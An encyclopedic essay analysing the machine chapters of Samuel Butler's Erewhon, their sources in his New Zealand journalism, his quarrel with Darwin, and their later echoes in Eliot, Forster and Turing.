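# "The Book of the Machines" in Samuel Butler's Erewhon (1872) and its legacy

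## The revolution in Erewhon and the argument for destroying the machines

"The Book of the Machines" is a fictional treatise in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon or, Over the Range* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has destroyed most of its machinery. Butler (1835–1902), an English clergyman's son, declined to enter the Church after Cambridge and farmed sheep in New Zealand from 1860 to 1864. Roger Robinson's entry "Butler, Samuel" (1990) in the Dictionary of New Zealand Biography traces the novel's mountain journey to Butler's own explorations there. The country's name is an anagram of "nowhere", and its people reverse many Victorian customs. Their courts punish the sick, while embezzlers receive treatment and sympathy.

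Butler based the treatise, which grew out of articles from 1863 and 1865, on the theory of evolution that Charles Darwin had published in 1859. Darwin explained evolution by natural selection, in which members of a species vary, and inherited variations that help them survive and reproduce become more common over the generations. Over very long periods, these small changes add up to new species.

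In the novel, a young Englishman crosses a mountain range into Erewhon, where a magistrate discovers his watch and looks at it with hatred. The magistrate takes him to the town museum, where rusted pieces of steam engines and an old railway carriage are in the same room as a case of clocks and watches, and the Englishman gives up his own watch to the collection. Much later, an antiquary gives him a reprint of the book that turned Erewhon against machines. Some five hundred years earlier (four hundred in an earlier chapter), the book had set off a revolution and then a civil war between machinists and anti-machinists. The anti-machinists won the war, which reportedly halved the population.

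The narrator's abridged translation of the treatise appears in three chapters, *The Book of the Machines* and two more headed *The Machines*. He left out parts he found too obscure. An unnamed Erewhonian professor wrote the treatise, and his opinions are not necessarily Butler's.

### Consciousness in cinders, plants and engines

The writer starts with the young earth, a hot ball with a cooling crust. An observer who knew no physical science would have said that nothing conscious could ever develop there, yet consciousness did appear. The writer argues that another kind of mind may therefore appear one day, as different from animal minds as animals are from vegetables, and thinks it is beginning in the more advanced machines.

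This answers the objection that mindless matter cannot give rise to mind, but it gives no reason to think machine consciousness is likely. Most of the matter on the young earth never became conscious, and the story of the cinder would be an equally good argument that gravel will one day have minds. Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, criticizes the writer more harshly for denying the uniformity of natural processes over time, which scientific method has to assume. That seems too strong, because the imagined observer goes wrong through ignorance of physics, and the laws could have been the same throughout.

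The writer next disputes the distinction between mechanical and conscious action. He describes a plant whose petals close on a fly but ignore a raindrop or a bit of stick, and a potato in a dark cellar that sends its shoots along the floor and up the wall to the window. People call such behaviour mechanical because plants have no brains, but the writer suspects that every human sensation is chemical and mechanical too, and suggests asking what kind of levers a man is made of rather than what his temperament is. He also finds no firm line between machines and the products of living bodies, since a hen's eggshell is a device for holding the egg, just as an egg-cup is for holding the shell.

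He then puts the matter as a choice between two positions:

- Perhaps a good deal of apparently mechanical action contains some consciousness. In that case the higher machines already have the germs of it.
- Perhaps plants and crystals have no consciousness at all. In that case, if evolution is true, human beings descend from things that had none, and conscious machines could descend from unconscious ones in the same way.

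This is a better argument than the cinder, because it works whether or not the sceptic grants that plants are conscious. But both conclusions are weak. If plants are conscious, machines have only "germs" of consciousness. If they aren't, it follows only that conscious machines are not improbable from the outset. The plant and the potato show that purposeful behaviour is a poor test for consciousness, so the potato's behaviour isn't evidence that it feels anything. Atmore refers here to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who would describe the potato as having a problem (how to reach the light) without supposing that it is a problem *for* the potato. One could describe a steam engine in the same way.

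### Speed and reproduction

The writer says that machines improve far faster than living things. He supposes for the sake of argument that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, and compares this with the progress machines have made in the last thousand. If the whole history of conscious life took a single day, those thousand years would take up a little over the last four seconds. He adds that the world may well last another twenty million years, which is 20,000 times as long as machines have taken to make this progress.

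He fears no existing machine, but he is worried by how fast machines are changing. He compares present machines to the early saurians and future ones to man. Size has little to do with this development, since the delicate watch developed from the cumbrous clock. He allows that children might one day learn the differential calculus from their nurses, but he doubts it, and he sees no human improvement that could offset the machines' progress. He also refuses to rely on people's moral influence over machines, because he would never put much trust in a machine's moral sense.

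The contrast in speed is real, but he has no common unit for comparing a loom's progress with a mollusc's. He also gives no reason why fast progress over a thousand years should continue for a million. The contrast does support his sense of urgency, because if there is any danger and it grows quickly, people have only a short time to check it.

Evolution also requires reproduction, and an obvious objection is that nobody has seen two vapour-engines (Butler's term for steam engines) with their young playing outside the shed. The writer replies that any system for reproduction is a reproductive system, and that other machines already make nearly all machines. People have to help, but red clover also needs the humble bee (bumblebee) to reproduce, and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of clover's system, and people could be part of the machines' system in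 the same way.

A second objection is that machines do not produce their own kind, since a thimble never made a thimble. The writer answers that a butterfly doesn't directly produce a butterfly either. It lays an egg, which becomes a caterpillar and then a chrysalis. Most ants and bees never breed, and certain classes of machine might likewise do the breeding for the rest. He also thinks it a mistake to treat a complicated machine as a single creature. He compares it to a city, and argues that each part of a vapour-engine has its own breeders in the workshops that make only that part.

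All this shows that reproduction with outside help is still reproduction. The analogy fails, however, because people control how machines reproduce. Engineers design the next engine and buyers decide which engines are worth repeating, so the process is closer to stock-breeding than to natural selection. Unlike bees with clover, people can also decide together to let machines die out, and the writer is trying to persuade them to do so. He therefore needs to explain why they would find it so hard to stop.

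### Dependence, and the engine driver's will

The writer begins by fairly stating the most natural objection to the argument so far. The objection is that machines exist to serve, that people scrap them as soon as they fail to, and that a vapour-engine is only a more economical sort of horse. He answers that a servant can become a master by steps too small to notice. He compares stokers to cooks who feed their engines, and describes colliers, coal merchants and the crews of coal ships as an army of servants. He suspects, though he has no count, that more people now look after machinery than look after other people.

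Competition keeps people improving machines. Animals advance by struggling with one another, "the weaker die, the stronger breed", but machines cannot struggle, so people do it for them. People who invent better machines and scrap the worse ones prosper, while those who neglect machines fall behind, suffer "in a variety of ways", and may die. A manufacturer with old looms, for example, loses business to one with new looms. This process requires neither malice nor awareness in the machines.

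Atmore considers dependence the core of the Erewhonian case, and the text supports this reading. The writer's two main causes for alarm are speed and the machines' acquisition of what he calls stomachs, not consciousness. A spade is powered by the food the digger eats, whereas a vapour-engine burns its own coal. He also describes how the engine looks after itself. It supplies itself with oil, signals its needs to its attendants, and controls its own strength through a governor, a device that regulates the steam according to the engine's speed. Engineers keep the improvements that help it cope with emergencies. He expects this "self-regulating self-acting power" to prove better than any intellect, so a machine might surpass people in his sense without having much of a mind.

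However, depending on machines does not by itself make people subject to them. The writer himself says that civilisation needs machines almost as much as the body needs air, and nobody is a slave to air. To get from dependence to subjection, he needs his forecast that machines will gradually take over the work people still do for them, which rests on a disputable extrapolation from the speed of their development. His point about competition is stronger. It explains why individuals cannot simply opt out, and why he wants a rule binding the whole country.

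In the last of the three chapters, which concludes *The Machines*, the writer takes up the objection that a vapour-engine has no will of its own. He replies that nothing has. A man's action at any moment depends on his constitution and on the forces acting on him. If two identical cowards met two identical terrors, a thousand years apart, we would expect them to run away in exactly the same way. Human conduct looks free, he argues, because nobody knows all its causes.

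The writer gives the example of an engine driver, who seems able to stop the train whenever he pleases but pleases to stop only where his employers have told him to or where something blocks the line. He obeys his employers because they provide him with food and warmth, which also keep the engine going in the form of coal and heat. The writer doesn't conclude that effort is pointless. He argues that no one would plough without trusting that similar causes bring similar results.

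If the writer is right about the driver, regular behaviour is no longer evidence that a machine isn't alive. His argument makes driver and engine equally subject to causes, but it does not show that the engine is conscious. He admits that the man is conscious of his wants and the engine does not seem to be. He calls this difference temporary and refers back to his earlier arguments, which established only that machine consciousness is possible. Atmore finds a further inconsistency, since an earlier passage describes engines turning "churlish" and refusing to work, as if they could choose. That may just be colourful language for a breakdown, which the writer elsewhere attributes to an unsuspected flaw.

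### Domestic animals and the three-hundred-year demand

Some Erewhonians, the writer reports, see nothing wrong with the forecast even if it is correct. People treat their horses and dogs kindly, and machines would have good reason to treat people kindly, because they would need them to raise their young, nurse their sick and dispose of their dead. The machines would rule with a rod of iron, "but they will not eat us", though the same Erewhonians hold that being eaten has made cattle happier on the whole. They expect the change to come too slowly to shock anyone, probably over more than ten thousand years. Most people, they argue, would accept any arrangement that brought them better food and clothing at a lower price, and it would be foolish to turn down a benefit merely because the machines gained more.

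This is the most serious challenge in the treatise, because the people who raise it accept every prediction but deny that there is anything to fear. The writer has no argument against it. He says that he has nothing in common with such people, and that the thought of his race being surpassed horrifies him as much as the thought of having non-human ancestors. If even one of his ancestors a million years ago had been another kind of being, he says, he would lose all self-respect.

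His horror here fits badly with his earlier account of evolution. A chapter earlier he had told his readers that the chances and changes of many millions of years moulded the human body into its present shape, and his choice between two positions had relied on the possibility that humans descended from unconscious things. One can still value human independence for its own sake, and many readers will share the feeling, but the evolutionary argument does not support that value and, taken literally, rather undermines it.

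His remedy is more moderate than his alarm suggests, since he rules out destroying every machine. By "machine" he means any device, down to knives, levers and clothing, and he thinks that people stripped of all these, and of the knowledge to make more, would be extinct in six weeks. A few people might survive, but within a year or two they would "become worse than monkeys". Even giving up steam would be terrible, because steam has allowed the population to grow, and losing it would be like suddenly doubling the population without any more food. He accepts this suffering to avoid something worse later.

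So he asks for an immediate stop to mechanical progress and for the destruction of all improvements made in the last three hundred years. He would prefer to include another two hundred but is willing to compromise, though he says anything less than three hundred will be insufficient.

He never explains where the number comes from. The two halves of the demand also rest on different grounds. If existing machines are harmless and only their rate of improvement is dangerous, a ban on new inventions would be enough. The case for destroying old machines must rest on people's dependence on them, and on the argument that people should give up as many as they can while they are still able to.

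### The reply: machines as limbs

Only one Erewhonian made a serious attempt to answer the treatise. He said that machines are part of the human body, detachable "extra-corporeal limbs". Other animals' limbs are all attached to their bodies, but man is a "machinate mammal" whose limbs lie about in various parts of the world, some hundreds of miles away. When a man digs, the spade's handle and shaft serve as additional bone and the iron plate as a new hand. An umbrella is an organ for keeping off the rain. A man carries his memory in his pocket-book, and a train is a giant foot that five hundred people can own at once. He argued that since the earliest accidental use of a stick, human beings have developed mainly by adding to themselves, and that civilisation has grown up along with the additions.

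If this is right, the treatise goes wrong at the start, because humanity and the machines are not two separate parties, one of which could supplant the other. Atmore calls this a category mistake, since machines constitute human territory and so cannot encroach on it. The two Erewhonians' views are nevertheless closer than they look. According to Critical Posthumanism, a website on ideas of the human and the technological, both think that people and their tools have made each other. The anti-machinist does say that machines make man what he is as much as man makes them, but he and his opponent draw opposite conclusions from this.

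The second writer draws some odd conclusions from his idea that machines are limbs. The rich have more limbs than the poor, he argues, and only millionaires have the full set. Someone who can order a special train is a more highly organised creature than someone who can only walk. Bankers and merchants can speak across the country in a second, he says, while the souls of the poor are stuck in matter like a fly in treacle. He sees poor people's deference to the rich as natural respect for a higher animal, like a dog's for a man. The Erewhonians took from him their custom of rating men by horse-power, and the narrator's host, a wealthy embezzler, is rated at 500,000 or more.

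He fears that machines will weaken the human body. Because they make up for weakness, they make competition among people less severe, so people of inferior physique would escape detection and pass their inferiority on to their descendants. In the end the whole body might become a useless remnant, leaving a man who was "nothing but soul and mechanism". This argument applies natural selection to the users of machines instead of the machines. His view is surprisingly close to that of his opponent, who had imagined man as an aphid living on machines and tickling them, since both expect the human body to fare badly in the partnership.

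The reply to the treatise works better for spades and umbrellas, which do nothing until somebody picks them up, than for an engine with a governor, which regulates its own speed. Calling such an engine a limb doesn't establish who directs it. The second writer, at least in the narrator's summary, never discusses self-regulation or the speed of improvement, the first writer's chief reasons for alarm.

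### Two hundred and seventy-one years

The Erewhonians decided that the first writer had made the stronger case, and then argued for several years over how far back the destruction of machines should extend. The dispute was over a kind of mangle, a machine for pressing laundry, that many washerwomen used. The authorities finally ruled it dangerous, and all parties agreed on a limit of 271 years, which was just long enough to include it. The first writer had called 300 years the minimum.

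The treatise gives no reason to single out a mangle. It presumably ran on the washerwoman's arm, so in the writer's terms it had no stomach, and it regulated nothing. A cut-off date is easy to enforce because nobody has to decide which machines are dangerous, but it also condemns harmless ones. The law also forbade all further inventions and would treat offenders as having typhus fever, one of the worst crimes in a country that treats illness as a crime.

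The civil war came as a reaction to the destruction and very nearly reversed it. The Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion, members of the Erewhonian university, insisted that the anti-machinists use every known improvement in the art of war while the fighting lasted, and the combatants invented several new weapons. This fits the treatise's point about competition, since even the enemies of machinery risked defeat if they fell behind in it. The same professors kept the victors from following their principles to their logical conclusion and abolishing all mechanical appliances. The victors still wrecked the more complicated machines and burned the engineers' workshops and every treatise on mechanics.

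Three centuries later, when people no longer felt strongly about the subject, scholars began digging out the fragments as curiosities, and these fill the museums. The narrator says that the Erewhonians "cut their throats in the matter of machinery", blames their habit of giving up common sense whenever a philosopher offers them logic, and adds in a footnote that he does not believe the professor's theory.

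## What Butler meant, and his quarrel with Darwin

The narrator's disbelief does not settle what Butler thought. When *Erewhon* appeared, Butler had been writing about machines for nine years. He had argued in print both that they would come to rule mankind and that this view was mistaken.

### The newspaper articles

Butler first tried out the idea in *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter published in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* on 13 June 1863 under the pen name Cellarius. He asked what kind of creature would succeed man as ruler of the earth, and answered that people were building it themselves. He expected the machines to be morally better than people as well as stronger. They would feel no jealousy or greed and have no guilty conscience. People would live under them as horses and dogs live under people, and would probably be more comfortable than in their "present wild state".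 In the closing paragraphs, however, he called for "war to the death" against every machine and a return to the primeval condition of the race. He added that if anyone thought this impossible, that only proved people were already slaves.

The ending hardly follows from what comes before, since Butler gave no reason to fight masters who would improve people's lives. He was plainly enjoying himself. He offered the subject as a gift to the members of the Philosophical Society, and in a footnote he identified the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe as a "rudimentary organ", the remnant of a broad, flat foot that kept the heat of early pipes off the table. The footnote is reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), a collection of his New Zealand journalism. It also distinguishes the selection of machines from natural selection, a distinction that the treatise in the novel blurs. Butler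 wrote that people select machines, and do so faster than nature selects animals, but that they can make mistakes.

"The Mechanical Creation", which appeared in a London paper called the *Reasoner* on 1 July 1865, was an enlarged version of this letter. Butler recalled in his 1901 preface to *Erewhon* that he then rewrote and enlarged it again for the novel. There he fixed the weakest part of the argument: the treatise's opponents now look forward to machines as kindly masters, while its author refuses to trust a machine's moral sense. The treatise also calls for destroying only three hundred years of improvements, rather than every machine. In 1863 Butler had expected humans to go on delivering young machines, at least until machines grew reproductive organs that nobody could yet imagine. The novel compares humans to the bee that pollinates clover, which makes human help part of the machines'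 reproductive system from the start.

On 29 July 1865, four weeks after "The Mechanical Creation", *The Press* printed "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night thoughts"), which Butler had sent from London. In it he corrected "a previous correspondent" (Butler himself) for treating machines as living beings that would triumph over mankind. He now argued that machines were extra limbs. In his account, the process began when a monkey learned to carry a stick, and walking with the stick gradually taught its descendants to stand upright. Better hands and tools gave them more to examine, so the mind grew with the body. Butler thought bee civilisation seemed to stand still because the bee was "poorly off for hands" and had never thought of adding to them.

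The reply in the novel takes its examples of the train, umbrella and pocket-book from this article, along with the idea of rating people by horse-power. The fear that machines will make the body degenerate is new in the novel. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter in a history of ideas about self-reproducing machines, notes this change from the hopeful tone of 1865.

Butler opened "Lucubratio Ebria" by pretending to have written it over hot whisky, but in a covering letter he said that he had written it "upon tea" and hardly a sentence without deliberation. Judging by the dates in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he seems to have written it before "The Mechanical Creation", although it was published later. If so, he returned to the case for hostile machines just after refuting it, which suggests that he was trying out arguments more than expressing a settled fear of machinery.

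In 1901 Butler recalled that a second article in *The Press*, published "shortly after" the first, had treated machines from a different point of view and supplied a few pages of the novel. He had no copy. The description fits "Lucubratio Ebria", but that appeared two years after the first. When J. B. Primrose asked *The Press* about the missing article, the editor pointed to a letter of 15 September 1863 headed "From Our Mad Correspondent" (*Butler and Mesopotamia*, 1960). Professor Joseph Jones, who had studied Butler's New Zealand years, thought Butler had very likely written it.

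The 1863 letter fits the date better, but "Lucubratio Ebria" contains the images that reappear in the novel. Butler's memory for dates was also unreliable by then. In 1901 he guessed that a letter from Darwin belonged to 1864, but Henry Festing Jones (1912), in *Samuel Butler's lost dialogue*, showed that Darwin had written it in 1865. Butler probably meant "Lucubratio Ebria", though he may have combined two articles in his memory.

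### The bishop's *Analogy*

Some reviewers of *Erewhon* took the machine chapters as an attempt to make Darwin's theory look absurd. In the preface to the second edition, dated 9 June 1872, Butler said that nothing could be further from his intention and that he had "the most profound admiration" for the theory. He was surprised that no reviewer had thought of another book, which he declined to name, as the natural target for a satire on "the specious misuse of analogy".

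Butler had already told Darwin privately, in a letter of 11 May 1872, that the book he had in mind was "Butler's analogy". He called the idea that machines would supplant mankind "obviously absurd". He wrote that he had first developed it "for mere fun" and had put it into the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity and distortion can make an absurd proposition plausible. He gave three reasons for hiding which book he meant: *Erewhon* already contained as much religious heresy as it could bear, an explanation would have made the argument less plausible, and the chapters were more amusing without one.

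The book was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736) by Joseph Butler, an Anglican clergyman who later became Bishop of Durham. He wrote it against the deists, who believed that God had made the world but rejected Christian revelation. They objected that scripture was obscure and that God's conduct in it often seemed unjust. Bishop Butler answered that nature is obscure and seems unjust too, yet the deists accepted that God had made it, so they could not consistently reject scripture because of the same difficulties.

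The bishop also used analogy more boldly, to make particular doctrines credible. He argued that worms turn into flies and birds break out of their shells, so living things can survive enormous changes, and death may be another of them. In his view, eyes and limbs are only instruments, like spectacles or an artificial leg, so a person might outlast the loss of the whole body. He admitted that such reasoning gives only probability, but held that people have to live by probability, and that even a low probability should affect what they do when a great deal is at stake.

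The resemblance to the machine chapters is close enough to give Butler's explanation some support beyond his own word. Like the bishop, the treatise argues from past transformations to a future one, and from a bare possibility to a duty to act. It asks whether there is not "enough analogy existing at the present moment" to make people uneasy. The bishop's example of an artificial leg also resembles the detachable limbs in the reply. However, the parody affects only the bishop's bolder analogies. It leaves intact his argument against the deists, which is about consistency and does not require any further likeness between nature and scripture.

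There are also reasons to be cautious about Butler's letter to Darwin. He admired Darwin, and critics had accused him of mocking Darwin's life's work, so it suited him to name another target. By his own account, he was having fun with the idea before he had an aim for it. The *Analogy* could explain why he put the chapters into *Erewhon*, but not why he wrote the earlier letter of 1863.

Darwin seems to have accepted the explanation. Butler visited him at his home in Kent on 19 May and, as Festing Jones's collected letters show, gave him drawings of dogs that Darwin used in his book on the expression of the emotions. Later that month Butler wrote that he had set himself "quite straight in the preface about having intended no villainy by the machines". The letters of 1872 and 1873 are evidence against John Osborne's claim that Darwin was offended, which he makes in *In New Zealand, the young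 Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*, a short web entry on the 1863 article.

### Parody or philosophy?

Atmore also reads the chapters as a parody of argument by analogy, but he focuses more on another clergyman, William Paley, who argued in *Natural Theology* (1802) that animal bodies are complex in the way that machines are and so, like machines, must have had a designer. Butler kept the comparison and drew the opposite conclusion. On this reading, the potato in the cellar is a reduction to absurdity, since potatoes would have to be cunning if purposeful behaviour proved a conscious purpose. Atmore thinks Butler also satirises Darwin for moving too easily between breeders' selection and natural selection, but less than critics have usually supposed.

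Allen (2023), in *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy*, doubts that the chapters were a parody. He finds it odd that a satirist would expect everyone to miss his point. His main evidence comes from *Luck, or Cunning?* (1887), in which Butler described all his other writing on biology as a development of the chapter on machines, and said that he did not yet fully know what he meant when he wrote it. Allen concludes that Butler was seriously attacking the division between living and lifeless things.

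This is good evidence of where the ideas led, but weaker evidence about 1872. A writer can find a use for his own joke fifteen years later, and Butler's remark allows for that. He never said in his later books on evolution that machines were about to supplant mankind. Of these ideas, he came to believe that tools are limbs and that there is no sharp line between the living and the mechanical. *Babbage Meets Darwin* goes further than Allen and treats the speeches in the novel as Butler's own thinking, because they grew out of his articles. But the treatise and the reply both grew out of his articles, and they contradict each other.

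The treatise author's horror of non-human ancestors suggests that Butler did not mean to ridicule Darwin, because it makes fun of people who find Darwin's conclusion disgusting. Butler had made fun of them before, in a dialogue he published in *The Press* in December 1862, reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*. One speaker sums up the *Origin of Species* as the claim that men come from monkeys, and so on back through hedge-sparrows and cheesemites to duckweed, and the other patiently explains the theory to him. Darwin came across the dialogue without knowing who had written it, and tried to get an English editor to reprint it because it gave "so clear and accurate a view" of his theory.

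The Erewhonians' conduct, from the new weapons to the haggling over the mangle, suggests that Butler's broader target was people who let an argument overrule their common sense. The narrator complains of this habit explicitly at the start of chapter 26, but the complaint is poor evidence for what Butler meant in 1872, because he almost certainly wrote the chapter for the 1901 edition. Butler said that he had added about sixty pages to that edition. Chapter 26, on the rights of animals, also leads straight into chapter 27, on the rights of vegetables, where a philosopher expounds a theory of heredity that Butler first published in 1877.

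Chapter 27 shows why it is risky to sort Butler's work into jokes and serious statements. The philosopher in this comic chapter proves that eating vegetables is as wrong as eating meat, yet in the preface Butler called the theory he gave this philosopher "quite sound". Butler could also argue solemnly for something he did not believe. *The Fair Haven* (1873) appears to be a pious defence of the Gospels but undermines them throughout. Darwin wrote to him, in a letter printed with Festing Jones's article, that if he had not known who wrote it he would never have suspected the author of being unorthodox. Darwin also praised Butler's power to "think the thoughts of the man you pretend to be".

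Butler's account in the letter of May 1872 is largely right about the prediction. He did not expect machines to take over, and he built the argument to show how far clever comparisons can lead people. He seems not to have noticed at first that he half agreed with some of the comparisons.

### From limbs to inherited memory

*Life and Habit*, published in November 1877, grew out of the idea that machines are limbs. If a spade is a limb that people have made, perhaps an arm is a tool that living things made for themselves, through need and effort over many generations. Allen quotes Butler's view that organs inside and outside the body are both "things which we have made for our own convenience". The difficulty is that nobody remembers making an arm, and no embryo seems to know how it makes one.

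Butler's answer was that people know best what they are least aware of knowing. A beginner at the piano attends to every note, but practice makes the skill unconscious, so an experienced pianist can play a fugue while holding a conversation. A newborn baby swallows and breathes with the same ease but has had no time to practise. Butler inferred that its ancestors had done the practising. In his theory, instinct is memory, and so is heredity in general. He argued that an embryo can remember what its parents did because it was once physically part of them, as they were of their own parents, in an unbroken line back to the first living cell.

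Most evolutionists of the time, Darwin included, believed that creatures could pass on some characteristics acquired during life, but nobody could say how. Butler thought memory explained it. He combined this idea with the older theory of the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck (1744–1829), in which animals meet new needs by changing their habits, the habits gradually change their organs, and their offspring inherit the result. Darwin's natural selection preserves useful variations but does not produce them. Butler complained that Darwin left their origin to luck, and he wanted the creature's own effort to direct them. He later summed up the disagreement in the title *Luck, or Cunning?* Without that effort, he argued, selection would lead only to stagnation.

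Butler was right that Darwin could not explain why variations arise, but it doesn't follow that selection needs variations with a purpose. A farmer who breeds from his best sheep will improve the flock without knowing why some lambs have better wool, as Butler, a former sheep farmer, had himself pointed out in his 1862 dialogue. Around 1890 the German biologist August Weismann also objected that reproductive cells separate from the rest of the body so early that experience can hardly reach them. Butler replied that even a tiny effect would be enough if it accumulated. Later genetics contradicted him. Mutations do not arise because an animal needs them, and children do not inherit the skill their parents gained by practising the piano.

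The book had some good readers, including Alfred Russel Wallace, the co-discoverer of natural selection, who praised its originality in the journal *Nature*. But a zoologist friend of Butler's recalled that most professional biologists took it for "a gigantic joke". Although Butler had insisted in the book that he was in earnest, he had trouble getting people to believe him after *Erewhon*.

### The quarrel with Darwin

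In May 1879 Butler published *Evolution, Old & New*, which compared Charles Darwin's theory with those of Lamarck, Buffon (a French naturalist, 1707–1788) and Darwin's grandfather Erasmus Darwin (1731–1802). All three had argued that species change, and Butler accused Darwin of taking credit that belonged partly to them. He repeated the charge for years, and in *Luck, or Cunning?* he listed ninety-seven places in the *Origin* where, he said, Darwin had written "my theory" or something similar, sometimes referring only to descent with modification. Allen largely sides with Butler, and adds that Darwin dismissed Buffon without having read him.

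Butler had a fair point about that phrase and about Buffon. But Darwin had included a historical sketch of earlier writers in the *Origin* from the third edition onwards, and his main claim to originality was natural selection, together with the mass of evidence he had collected. Allen finds natural selection in a 1756 passage by Buffon, which sets the unlimited fertility of living things against the difficulties that keep their numbers down. That passage explains what limits populations, but not how small inherited differences between the survivors could add up to a new species. Butler himself granted that it was Darwin who had persuaded the public.

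The accusation reversed what Butler had said in New Zealand. In 1863 another writer in *The Press*, probably the Bishop of Wellington, had suggested that Darwin was grinding out old tunes like a barrel-organ. Butler angrily defended Darwin, and his editor remarks in *Canterbury Pieces* on how contemptuous Butler then was of Erasmus Darwin's claims.

The disagreement became personal in November 1879, when Darwin published *Erasmus Darwin*, a short life of his grandfather followed by a translated essay by Ernst Krause, a German science writer. Krause's essay had first appeared in the German magazine *Kosmos* in February, three months before Butler's book. Darwin mentioned this in his preface and noted that Butler's book had come out since. But Krause had revised the essay in the meantime, with Butler's book in front of him, and had added a closing sentence saying that anyone who tried to revive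 Erasmus Darwin's system showed weak thinking and was behind the times. Darwin's preface did not mention the revision, so it looked to readers as though an impartial scholar had condemned Butler's position before Butler published it.

Butler obtained the original German, found that the sentence was not there, and wrote to Darwin on 2 January 1880 to ask for an explanation. Darwin answered the next day that Krause had altered the essay before it was translated. He said that authors did this so often that it had not occurred to him to mention it, but that he would mention it if the book were reprinted. Butler thought this inadequate, because the false impression was public and Darwin was offering to correct it only in an edition that might never appear. He set out his complaint in the *Athenaeum*, a literary weekly, on 31 January.

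Darwin drafted two replies for the *Athenaeum*. While writing them he remembered that he had put a sentence about Krause's changes into an early proof, and that it had been dropped by accident before publication. This explanation would have answered the charge of deceit, but members of his family and his friend the biologist T. H. Huxley advised him that a reply would only give Butler more attention, and he sent neither draft. Butler took the silence as an admission. He told the whole story later that year in *Unconscious Memory*, which also included a translation of a lecture by the physiologist Ewald Hering, who had reached the theory of heredity as memory before Butler. That year Butler also looked through his old letters from Darwin and wrote "Very nice and kind" on the one about *The Fair Haven*.

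Butler had good reason to complain. The preface misled readers to his disadvantage, and Darwin could easily have published a short correction. Butler's belief that Darwin had misled them on purpose was natural in the circumstances, but wrong. The two men never cleared the matter up with each other; Darwin died in 1882 and Butler in 1902. In 1911 Festing Jones, working with Darwin's son Francis, published the letters and the story of the lost sentence in a pamphlet, *Charles Darwin and Samuel Butler: A Step towards Reconciliation*.

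## The chapters read as a warning about machine intelligence

### Eliot and Forster

While Butler was quarrelling with Darwin, he came to believe that the novelist George Eliot had "cribbed" *Erewhon* in *Shadows of the Coming Race*, a short chapter in her last book (1879). In it, the narrator discusses machines with a friend, Trost, who is confident that ours will one day be the best of all possible worlds. The narrator fears that machines will learn to supply, repair and reproduce themselves. The machines would put labourers out of work first and the best minds later, and people would grow "pale, pulpy, and cretinous" before dying out.

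Most of this could have come from Butler, but Eliot left out the revolution and made her machines unconscious. Her narrator imagines them carrying on silent discussions on a planet where nobody is left "even to enjoy the silence". The treatise's author, who suspects that engines already have the germs of consciousness, never considers this possibility.

It is uncertain whether Eliot borrowed from Butler. *Babbage Meets Darwin* suggests that his friend Eliza Savage may have given him the idea that she did. Eliot had read the *Origin* within days of its publication, and her partner, George Henry Lewes, wrote about whether animals are machines, so she did not need Butler as a source. But her chapter's title alludes to Edward Bulwer-Lytton's novel *The Coming Race* (1871), and many readers had at first taken the anonymous *Erewhon* for its sequel. She probably knew of Butler's book, though that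 doesn't show that she copied it.

E. M. Forster, by contrast, acknowledged a debt to Butler. In his story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground in separate rooms, where a worldwide Machine meets all their physical needs. They exchange ideas while their bodies waste away. Then the apparatus that mends the Machine falls into disrepair, and their world collapses. In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, a survey of early writing about machines that reproduce and evolve, Taylor and Dorin (2018) see Butler's concerns reflected in the story.

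Forster's "The Machine Stops" mainly resembles the reply, whose author feared that the body would become a useless remnant. The Machine's collapse also recalls the treatise's warning that suddenly giving up steam would bring anarchy. But the Machine is not a rival species, and it destroys people by breaking down. Forster's 1951 acknowledgment of Butler is less specific than it sounds. He praised Butler's technique of mixing the actual with the impossible until readers cannot tell them apart, and the literary scholar Emelie Jonsson points out that Forster himself said he was answering H. G. Wells's optimistic futures.

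### Turing

Alan Turing (1912–1954), the mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, read *Erewhon* in his late teens. His mother remembered his fondness for it and thought that it "possibly" set him thinking about building an intelligent machine. *Irony with a Point*, a study of Turing's humour, quotes her recollection (Gonçalves, 2023). Her account is good evidence that he knew the book early, but she was guessing about its influence.

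An opponent of Turing's brought *Erewhon* into the public argument about machine intelligence before Turing did. In June 1949 Turing told *The Times* that he saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field of the human intellect and eventually compete on equal terms. Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, wrote to the paper urging responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from this programme. He warned that even materialists would have to guard, "like Butler's Erewhonians", against machines that might be hostile.

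The following year, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator questions a machine and a person, both unseen, and tries to tell which is which. The paper's bibliography lists chapters 23, 24 and 25 of *Erewhon*, misdated 1865. Turing never names Butler in the body of the paper, so it is unclear which point he meant the entry to support.

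One candidate is the objection Turing called "Heads in the Sand", that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we had better hope they are impossible. He thought the people who felt this needed consolation more than refutation. The treatise's author shares their dread, but he believes that machines will surpass people and wants to act before they do.

The paper's discussion of prejudice against machines comes closer to the treatise. Turing observed that people have seen thousands of machines, nearly all of them ugly and useful for only one narrow purpose, and wrongly conclude that no machine could be different. The treatise's author warns against the same inference when he calls the machines of his day infants, "mere skeletons without muscles and flesh".

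Turing also compared the making of intelligent machines with evolution. He proposed building a simple child machine and teaching it, instead of programming an adult mind. The experimenter would see how well it learned, alter the design and try again. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. Turing expected the process to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a remedy instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. Butler had made the same contrast in his 1863 footnote but not in the novel, so Turing may well have arrived at it independently.

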